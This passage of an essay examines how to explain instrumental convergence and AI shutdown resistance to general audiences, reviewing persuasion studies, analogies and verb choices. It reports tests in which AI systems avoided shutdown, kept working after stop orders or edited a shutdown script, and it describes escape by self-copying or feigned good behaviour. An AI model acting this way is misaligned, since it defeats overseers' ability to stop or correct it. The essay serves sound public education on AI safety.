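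The study had no comparison group that answered the questions twice without hearing the talk, or after hearing a talk on something else, so we can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of sitting in a sympathetic crowd or guessing which answer the speaker hoped for. Anonymity reduces the pressure to give the expected answer, but Kestin and Soares accept that it can't remove it. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study, so he had an interest in finding that such events work.

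Confidence rose along with the estimates, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and rose most among people who had known little. Kestin and Soares interpret this as a sign that people had updated their beliefs and gained clarity. But a good speaker can make an audience more worried and more certain even if some people don't follow the argument, and the questions did not cover why an AI might seek power or avoid being switched off.

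### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics object to warnings about rogue AI for a different reason. They fear that the warnings draw attention away from harm that AI already does, such as spreading misinformation or repeating social biases. The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their hypotheses in advance.

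Participants saw five headlines with short opening texts about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits, depending on their group. A control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated which outcomes AI could cause, how likely they were and how large their impact would be.

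Headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Concern about present harms did not fall consistently. The best evidence that the headlines distracted people from present harms came from the second study, in which ratings of the impact of those harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. In the third and largest study, the same rating rose by 0.11, too small a change to distinguish from no change.

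This is much better evidence than the Harvard survey because it comes from large randomised groups with a control. Given these results, reading a few alarming headlines is unlikely to make people stop caring about present harms. Hoes said in the University of Zurich's announcement that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

Rating scales can't settle the whole dispute, because a participant can rate every danger highly, while parliaments have limited time and research funders have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of describing AI in human terms, cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas can leave out documented harms. The review concludes that the Zurich result is evidence against distraction in individuals but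 leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation.

The experiments also show that a little text can persuade people. Five headlines with short opening texts were enough to raise concern about catastrophe, and that format leaves little room to explain why a machine would resist being switched off.

### Early tests of news reports

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for greater awareness of threats to humanity, tested whether media reports changed people's views in December 2022 and again in April 2023. In the second round, seven groups of 50 Americans each read or watched a different news item. Before and after, participants listed three events that could cause human extinction within a century. The Observatory looked for people who added AI to their list or moved it up.

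An item from The Economist had this effect on 52% of its audience. The figure was 48% for a CNN interview with Stuart Russell, a CNBC interview with Gary Marcus and an article by Yudkowsky in Time, and around 30% for two items from Fox News. The average estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction rose by about 4 to 11 percentage points, and Yudkowsky's article produced the largest increase.

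Fewer participants trusted Fox News, so the Observatory suggested that people respond more to sources they trust. That is plausible, but the items also differed in speaker, argument, length and format, any of which could explain the results. The Fox video even raised estimates of extinction risk about as much as the Economist item did. With 50 people per item, the gap between 52% and 48% is two people.

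This study also had no control group. Someone who has just watched a report about AI destroying humanity will probably think of AI when asked, minutes later, what could destroy humanity, so the question partly tests whether people remember what they just saw. The Observatory acknowledges that it measured only short-term effects.

Its figures are more useful as a historical record. Before seeing any news item, 6.9% of participants named AI as a possible cause of extinction in December 2022, and 12.3% did so in April 2023, after ChatGPT had become famous. The Observatory reports this as 178% growth, but the correct figure is 78%. A later update, the Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, tentatively attributes a further rise to faster progress in AI and what it calls the "rogue AI summer". People who name AI as a possible cause of extinction could have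 any explanation of the danger in mind, including a robot that hates people.

### Tests that compare messages

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which were most compelling. The work came from the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public to demand AI regulation, and two partner organisations. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling.

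Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. Trippenbach and colleagues state in their summary that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, but in their detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

They offer three psychological explanations: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and respond less to dangers they have never experienced. They didn't test any of these. Weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet messages about them did better than messages about existential risk, so avoiding such reminders can't be the whole explanation. The ranking also depended on the wording of individual messages, because each theme had only three. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health.

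Asking people to choose between messages measures the messages' relative appeal. A message can come last and still change minds, as the headlines in the Zurich experiments did. The test also doesn't measure whether people understood the messages. Talking about jobs may help someone gather signatures for a petition, but it doesn't explain why a machine might block its off-switch.

Only one of these message tests included instrumental convergence. Noah Wilson described the test on the Effective Altruism Forum as a pilot for work on building a public movement for AI safety. Wilson recruited 20 friends and relatives and 80 people from a paid online panel, and randomly gave each person one of four texts. The four texts presented experts' concerns, the argument from literal goals and instrumental convergence, an analogy about a child who must hire someone to run a trillion-dollar company, and a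 story in which people gradually lose control of AI.

Overall, 79% of participants said the text had made them more concerned. The story produced the largest average increase, 1.88 points on Wilson's scoring scale, and the text on instrumental convergence produced the smallest, 1.24. The differences between the four texts were not statistically significant (p = 0.179), so they could easily be due to chance. The study had no control group, and it asked people how the reading had affected their concern, which makes "more concerned" seem a natural answer.

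Even a reliable difference would have been hard to interpret. The convergence text correctly explains that an AI might try to prevent its shutdown "not because it wants to live, but to succeed at its assigned goal". But it also covers thermostats, a boat-racing program that kept hitting the same targets, and a chatbot that threatened a philosophy professor, so a weak response could have been to any of these.

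Wilson included the argument because explaining agents and instrumental goals had often helped in conversations with people who objected that AI is just a machine without desires. An average over all participants doesn't show whether the explanation works for people with that objection. A larger study could test this better by asking participants beforehand why they doubt that a machine would resist shutdown, then comparing how each text affects people who give different reasons.

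### Recall is not comprehension

A search found no study that asked people to restate instrumental convergence or apply it to a new case, although one may exist. Field's reading test, for example, measured what experts believed and how convincing they found a passage.

The study by Hou and colleagues came closest. One of its articles about the dangers of AI briefly argues that an AI's goals would give it reason to seek power and resist shutdown. Readers then took a multiple-choice quiz, and 97 out of 100 got at least seven of nine questions right. But on power, readers were asked only which ways of seeking it the article had mentioned. The correct answer listed hacking, gaining resources, influencing politics and controlling infrastructure, so a reader who remembered the list could choose it even if they thought AI does these things out of greed.

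The researchers used the quiz only to exclude people who hadn't read carefully, and it was suitable for that. To test comprehension, it would need questions about cases that weren't in the article.

### A study that would test comprehension

Researchers could randomly assign people to read one of five short texts of equal length. Four would describe the same machine blocking its off-switch. Two of these would explain the task it was trying to finish, and two would leave the task out. Within each pair, one text would use neutral language and the other would say the machine "wanted to stay alive". The fifth text, a control, would be about recommendation systems. This design would test separately the effects of leaving out the task and of using human-sounding wording, in the kind of story people hear.

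Before and after reading, participants would answer the same questions about how likely advanced AI is to resist shutdown and how much this worries them. They would then explain in two or three sentences why a machine might block its off switch. Two people who didn't know which text a participant had read would score the explanation. To get full marks, the participant would have to say that being switched off would leave the machine's goal unfinished, without adding that they agree or find the prospect alarming.

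To test application, participants would consider pairs of new cases and judge in each whether the machine has a reason to block its switch.

| Machine | Case with a reason | Case without a reason |
|---|---|---|
| A robot whose only goal is a clean floor | Half the floor is still dirty | The floor is clean and will stay clean |
| A drone whose only goal is that a parcel arrives | No other drone can take it | Another drone will deliver it just as quickly and reliably |
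| A rover whose only goal is to collect a rock | Blocking the switch takes a second | Blocking the switch would drain the battery it needs for the job |
| A program that has one goal | The goal is to finish a long calculation | The goal is to be switched off |

A participant would get a point only for judging both cases in a pair correctly. People who think all machines fear death would answer "yes" every time and score nothing. People who think no machine could have a reason to resist being switched off would always answer "no" and also score nothing. Someone guessing at random would have a one in four chance of getting each pair right and about a 5% chance of getting at least three of the four, so three correct pairs would be a reasonable pass mark.

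The wording of the question matters because, as Thorstad stresses, an agent can have a reason to do something and still not do it. The paired cases test only whether people can recognise the reason. The questions about belief are the place to ask whether real AI systems will act on it.

A retest a month later would use different machines and repeat the questions about belief. Taking a test can help people remember, so only half of each group should take the comprehension test on the first day. The retest would then measure what the other half retained from reading alone, since most people who read a news story are never tested on it.

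The study would need more people than most of the studies described here. If 30% of people pass after reading a text without the goal and 40% pass after reading one that includes it, researchers would need about 350 test results for each kind of text to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With two texts of each kind and half of the participants tested on the first day, this means 350 readers per text, or 1,750 in total. If 30% of them didn't return, the retest would still have about 490 people for each kind of text. Hoes and Gilardi recruited at least 3,000 people for each of their experiments, so a sample of this size is realistic.

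Such a study could test Field's suggestion that doubt about AI risk often comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments. If the texts that explain the goal greatly improved comprehension but left people no more convinced than the comparison text, the suggestion would look weak, at least for this argument. If the texts that leave out the goal were as persuasive as those that explain it, the story would be convincing people without the reasoning. The study could also identify people who became more worried but failed the comprehension test. Existing studies can't distinguish them from people who were persuaded because they understood.

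Researchers would have to be careful when comparing people who pass the comprehension test with those who don't, because the two groups may already differ in education or interest in AI. Only the comparisons between texts would be fully randomised, since researchers can randomly assign what people read but not whether they understand it.

It would also matter who ran the study. The Observatory, the Seismic Foundation, Wilson and Soares all want the public to take AI risk more seriously, and a critic of the argument might be just as keen to find that it fails. A supporter and a critic could design the study together, agree on the correct answers and publish their predictions before recruiting anyone. They would need to agree only on whether a robot has any reason to guard its switch once the floor is clean, even if they disagreed about whether AI is dangerous.

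## Analogies and wording for a general audience

Until someone runs a study like that, people who explain instrumental convergence have to choose examples by checking them against the argument. A useful analogy conveys at least one part of the argument, such as that an AI can't finish its goal if it is switched off or that it doesn't need feelings to resist, without suggesting something false about the rest.

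| Comparison | What it conveys | False inference it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclip maker | A harmless-sounding goal can give a machine a reason to gain resources and stay on | The danger lies in a silly goal |
| Corporation | A system can contain knowledge of what people value and not act on it | Greed is the cause |
| Gorillas | The weaker side depends on the stronger one | Intelligence leads to domination |
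| Ants | Harm doesn't require hatred | People are safe if they keep out of the way |
| Money | The same means helps with very different plans | The agent is greedy, or will stop at nothing |
| Computer update | Switching off in the middle of a task can spoil it | Somebody programmed the resistance |

Analogies can also make people think they have understood something when they haven't. In the experiments reported in *When Analogies Harm*, students read science texts with or without analogies, judged how well they had understood each one, and then took comprehension tests. When the texts contained analogies, some students became poor judges of which topics they had understood. Paper clips are familiar, so a listener may nod along to the paperclip story without following the argument.

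### Paper clips

Bostrom's paperclip maker is a very capable machine whose only goal is to make paper clips, and in the usual telling it turns the whole planet into them. The story gets the main point right, which is that the machine gains resources and protects itself because that leads to more paper clips, without anyone having given it a desire for power or a grudge against people.

The goal in the paperclip example is ridiculous, so people naturally respond as LeCun did, by complaining about "moronic objectives", and conclude that engineers only need to pick a sensible goal. A simple fix is to change the product. A machine whose only goal is to make as much malaria vaccine as possible would have the same use for factories, electricity and a disabled off-switch, because it can't make vaccine while it is switched off. People would still want to switch it off if it had taken a hospital's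 power supply to make more.

The paperclip maker's goal also has no end, which is why the story ends up involving the whole planet. Explaining shutdown resistance alone doesn't require an endless goal. A machine with an order for 500 paper clips has a reason to stay on until it has made the last one, but no reason to build a second factory if the first can fill the order in time.

### Chiang's corporation

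Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, compared an imaginary strawberry-picking AI to a technology start-up that keeps growing and destroys its competitors. He argued that the billionaires who fear such a machine had unconsciously created "a devil in their own image". He returned to the comparison in a New Yorker essay, *Will A.I. Become the New McKinsey?*, arguing that the doomsday to worry about is companies using AI to ruin the environment and the working class for their shareholders, rather than a machine making paper clips. Quanta Magazine quotes him describing capitalism as the machine that "will do whatever it takes to prevent us from turning it off".

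The comparison helps explain how a system can contain knowledge that it doesn't act on. In Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander gives the example of Facebook. The company "knows" that people enjoy meaningful friendships offline, since it consists of people who know this, but it has no incentive to act on that knowledge. The example is useful for answering people who expect a clever machine to know better than to pursue a harmful goal, because most readers have dealt with a company like that.

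The company analogy works less well for shutdown. A company that fights closure has employees who want to keep their jobs and owners who want to keep their money, so a reader can attribute the resistance to human greed or fear. A company set up to make a single film is a clearer example, because it has to stay in business until the film is finished, and afterwards its owners may close it themselves.

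Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization* (2017) presented Chiang's essay as a warning about predatory capitalism. According to NAB Amplify, Chiang is not convinced by the argument that AI is dangerous because it might develop its own goals and stop people from turning it off. Anyone who uses his corporation comparison to explain instrumental convergence is therefore using it to support an argument he doubts, and should expect some readers to know that.

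Alexander objects that AI's resemblance to corporations is no evidence that AI is safe. By the same logic, someone could call stars the real fusion power plants and conclude that nobody will ever build one on Earth. Several of his readers fairly replied that Chiang was writing about capitalism and that Alexander had given no reason of his own to expect dangerous AI. But Chiang did make one argument about AI, which one of those readers quoted. He wrote that superintelligence is such a vague idea that it could take almost any form "with equal justification", such as a kindly genie or a mathematician who does nothing but prove theorems.

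Instrumental convergence makes the genie and the mathematician more predictable than Chiang suggests, though it doesn't make either of them dangerous. They have different final goals, but both could use more computing power, and both have to keep running to get anything done.

### Gorillas and ants

Stuart Russell and others point out that the survival of gorillas now depends on what humans do, and ask what would happen to humans if machines became more intelligent than them. The comparison shows how badly a conflict could go for the weaker side, but it doesn't explain why one would start, because it includes no goal that the gorillas stand in the way of. Listeners have to supply a motive, and the easiest one is that clever species like to dominate, an idea LeCun and Zador mocked with their remark about horns.

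The gorilla comparison works better when it includes a motive. People have cleared gorillas' forests for farmland and timber, and most of them had nothing against gorillas. The comparison then makes much the same point as the one about ants, in which engineers building a dam need a valley and flood it, giving no weight to the anthill there.

Neither comparison explains shutdown resistance, though, because gorillas and ants can't switch people off. The engineers have no reason to target the ants, so a listener might conclude that people would be safe as long as they lived somewhere the machines didn't need. In the off-switch argument, people matter because they can interrupt the AI's work. The ant analogy would convey this if the ants could chew through the cables that control the dam. The engineers would then have a reason to keep the ants away from the cables, even though they didn't hate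 them.

### Money and a half-finished update

Money is the best common analogy for convergence itself. A baker who needs a new oven, a student who wants to become a doctor and a man who looks after his father have very different plans, but money would help with all of them, even if none of them values it for its own sake. The analogy also helps listeners see the limits of convergence, since they know that many people turn down overtime when they would rather be at home.

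Money may make people think of greed. Describing the plans before the money makes this less likely, because people then see the money as something the plans need.

An everyday example may help connect money to the off-switch. Many people have seen a computer display a message asking them not to turn it off while it installs an update. Switching it off halfway could spoil the installation, and the message disappears when the update is finished, so nobody thinks the computer is afraid. But a programmer wrote that message in advance, whereas an agent might work out for itself that a shutdown would interrupt its job, and then act to prevent it. Anyone who uses this example has to mention that difference, or listeners will assume that an AI resists shutdown only when somebody programs it to.

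### "Wants", "tries" and "fears"

The choice of verbs is more controversial than the choice of analogies. Quanta's essayist writes that people are frightened by a machine that wants something, not by one that knows a lot. If she is right, "the machine wants to stay on" alarms readers even when the writer means something mundane by it.

The usual defence of such words comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* explains that he thought the best way to predict some systems is to treat them as if they had beliefs and desires, which he called taking the intentional stance. His example was a chess program. Someone playing against it can predict its next move more easily by thinking "it wants to protect its queen" than by studying its circuits. Taking this stance doesn't commit anyone to a view about what the program really is or whether it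 feels anything.

A phrase is useful if it leads readers to correct predictions. "It wants to finish the delivery" implies that the machine will stop guarding its switch once the parcel has arrived, while "it wants to live" implies that it will keep guarding it. The choice of which goal to name therefore matters more than whether to use the word "wants".

Critics think the verb does harm anyway. Melanie Mitchell recommends plainer descriptions, such as saying that a system's output contains an answer rather than that the system knows it. Kambhampati and colleagues want researchers to call the text a model writes before its answer "intermediate computations" instead of "reasoning", because they think the word "reasoning" has led even experts to overestimate these systems. The review that reports both proposals suggests that researchers make themselves the subject of the sentence and describe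 what they observed.

Their best argument is that writers who use a mental verb can assume what is in dispute. This is a real problem with language models, because writing "it wanted to finish its maths" takes for granted that the model acted on a goal before the evidence has ruled out other explanations. Verbs can also affect whom people blame. The review cites Petersen and Almor, who found that describing AI systems as agents or as instruments influences how people divide responsibility for harm between a system and its creators.

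But neutral wording can leave out the purpose of an action, which readers need to know to predict when it might happen again. For example, "The system's output included a command that disabled the shutdown script" is accurate but doesn't explain what the command was for. Careful verbs also wouldn't stop people from seeing minds in all kinds of things. In a classic experiment that the review describes, people watched a short animation of moving triangles and circles and saw pursuit, conflict, fear and escape. In the experiment by Hou and colleagues, neutral wording made little difference to readers' beliefs.

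The review accepts mental terms as shorthand when the writer makes clear how far they apply. That suggests treating explanations of the theory differently from news reports of tests. In an explanation of the theory, "wants to finish its task" is fair, since the agent has a goal by definition. In a report of a test, it is better to say first what the system did, for example that it edited the script that would have shut it down, and then offer the motive as one possible explanation.

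"Tries" is a little safer than "wants", because people also say that a plant tries to reach the light, and few of them think the plant has feelings. "Fears", "begs" and "fights for its life" belong only in a text that claims the machine has a survival instinct. "Is programmed to resist" is also misleading, because the argument is that an AI would resist as a result of its goals, without anyone programming it to.

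### Research on correcting misconceptions

Explaining shutdown resistance usually means replacing an idea the audience already holds. Researchers in science education have studied a kind of writing designed for this, called a refutation text, which states a common misconception, says outright that it is wrong, and then explains the correct account. Schroeder and Kucera (2022), in *Refutation Text Facilitates Learning*, give an example about the peregrine falcon. Many people believe the bird is on the US list of endangered species. This isn't true, because the last subspecies came off the list in 1999.

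One theory is that this works because the reader has the old idea and the new one in mind together and can notice that they conflict. A text that gives only the correct facts may never bring the old idea to mind, so the reader can learn the facts and keep the misconception.

Schroeder and Kucera combined 44 comparisons covering 3,869 learners and found that refutation text had an average advantage of 0.41 standard deviations over other ways of presenting the material. *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions* (Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues, 2024) is a larger meta-analysis of 76 studies and 10,265 participants. It compared people who read a refutation text with people who read another text on the same subject.

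| Outcome | Studies | Average difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs | 67 | 0.37 higher |
| Inaccurate beliefs | 10 | 0.38 lower |
| Positive attitudes | 7 | 0.08 higher (not significant) |
| Positive emotions | 7 | 0.24 higher (not significant) |
| Negative emotions | 7 | 0.04 lower (not significant) |

A difference of 0.37 is modest. If scores follow a bell curve, the average reader of a refutation text does better than about 64% of the people who read the other text. Danielson and colleagues describe the advantage as consistent, but by their own estimate, the effect on accurate beliefs in a new study could plausibly fall anywhere between −0.53 and 1.26. They examined 26 features of the texts, readers and studies, and none explained why some texts worked better than others.

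Some communicators worry that repeating a false idea will make it more familiar and so more widely believed. Danielson and colleagues found no evidence that refutation texts generally backfire in this way. The texts also did not work significantly worse on controversial subjects such as climate change and vaccination, which is encouraging for anyone writing about AI.

A refutation can also work after people have encountered the misinformation, which may help here. Washington State University's *Facts alone fall short in correcting science misinformation* describes an experiment in which students read both misinformation and a correct text. Those who read the misinformation first and then plain facts did worst. Students who read a refutation had fewer misconceptions, whether they read it before or after the misinformation. Most adults have already come across the idea of a machine that is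 afraid to die, in a film or a headline, so an explanation of shutdown resistance will nearly always reach them after that idea has.

A search found no study that tested whether any of this works for AI risk. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) tries to correct mistaken ideas about topics such as memory, alignment and understanding, but doesn't include instrumental convergence. *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (2026) comes somewhat closer. It compares 162 students' explanations of why language models produce wrong or strange text, before and after a classroom activity about training such models. Mentions of misconceptions, such as that the model searches the web, fell from 37 to 10. But the activity was much more than a short text, and the misconceptions were about how models generate text. Wilson's text on instrumental convergence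 included half a sentence in refutation form, but the pilot didn't measure comprehension.

The format also calls for caution because it suits only questions with a settled answer, such as whether the falcon is on the list. The idea that only a machine that fears death could have a reason to stay on is just as easy to reject. But why a particular model resisted shutdown in a particular test is still an open question, so a text that declared one explanation correct and the others false would misuse the format.

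### A model explanation

This version is for a reader with no background.

> A machine can have a reason to resist being switched off without feeling anything, though many people think it would resist only if it were afraid to die. If a program's goal is to get 500 parcels of medicine to patients by Friday, and someone switches it off on Wednesday, some parcels won't arrive unless somebody takes over. The program therefore has a reason to block the switch. A program that was designing a bridge or booking a concert tour would have the same reason until its work was done. This applies only to a system that chooses actions by their likely results, knows that someone might switch it off, can prevent this without harming its own work, and has no stronger goal, such as obeying the people in charge. In tests, some AI systems have avoided a shutdown in the middle of a task, though clearer instructions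 usually made this much rarer. The tests don't show that AI systems fear death, and researchers disagree about the cause. The systems may have followed the reasoning above, copied human writing or misread their instructions.

Three questions are likely to follow, and each has a one-sentence answer.

- "Does it want to live?" It doesn't have to, because an unfinished task can be reason enough to stay on, and no test has shown that an AI system values survival for its own sake.
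- "Why not unplug it?" Usually we can, but a more capable system might foresee this and copy itself elsewhere, or behave well until unplugging it no longer works.
- "Is this happening now?" Sometimes, in tests: in 2025 and 2026, some AI systems carried on working after a warning or an order to stop, for reasons that researchers are still trying to establish.

### Why it is worded this way

The false idea that resistance requires fear appears once in the explanation, and the next sentence rejects it, as in a refutation text. The explanation rejects nothing else, so readers can accept all of it whether they are very worried about AI or think its dangers are exaggerated.

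The example uses medicine instead of paper clips so that the problem doesn't seem to come from a foolish goal. The Friday deadline keeps the story small and lets readers see that the program's reason to resist being switched off disappears once the deadline passes. The example includes "Nobody takes over" because a capable replacement would also remove that reason. The bridge and the concert tour show that different goals can lead to the same resistance, which a single example can't convey. Readers may side with the medicine program, though, and wonder why anyone would switch it off. A speaker with another half-minute could add that the program has been taking vans that a hospital needs.

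The text says that the program "has a reason" to block the switch, rather than that it will, for the reason Thorstad gives with his bank robbery example. The phrase also avoids "wants" and is only slightly longer. An editor is most likely to cut the third paragraph, which gives the conditions, but that would turn a conditional claim into a prediction about every machine. The paragraph also helps sceptics see where they disagree. Those who think chatbots are only tools will probably dispute the first condition, and those who trust engineers the last.

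The explanation leaves out superintelligence, human extinction and the term "instrumental convergence". Superintelligence and extinction need further arguments, and even most of the experts in Field's survey didn't know the term well. A written version could give the term at the end, because readers will need it to look the idea up.

The answers use "it doesn't have to" instead of a flat "no" because nobody knows enough about what goes on inside these systems to justify a "no". The answer about unplugging opens with agreement because the questioner is right about most of today's products. The answer about the present includes dates because it will be the first to become outdated.

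Nobody has tested this wording, but a speaker can check it on the spot by asking whether the program would still have a reason to block the switch if another program could finish the deliveries just as well.
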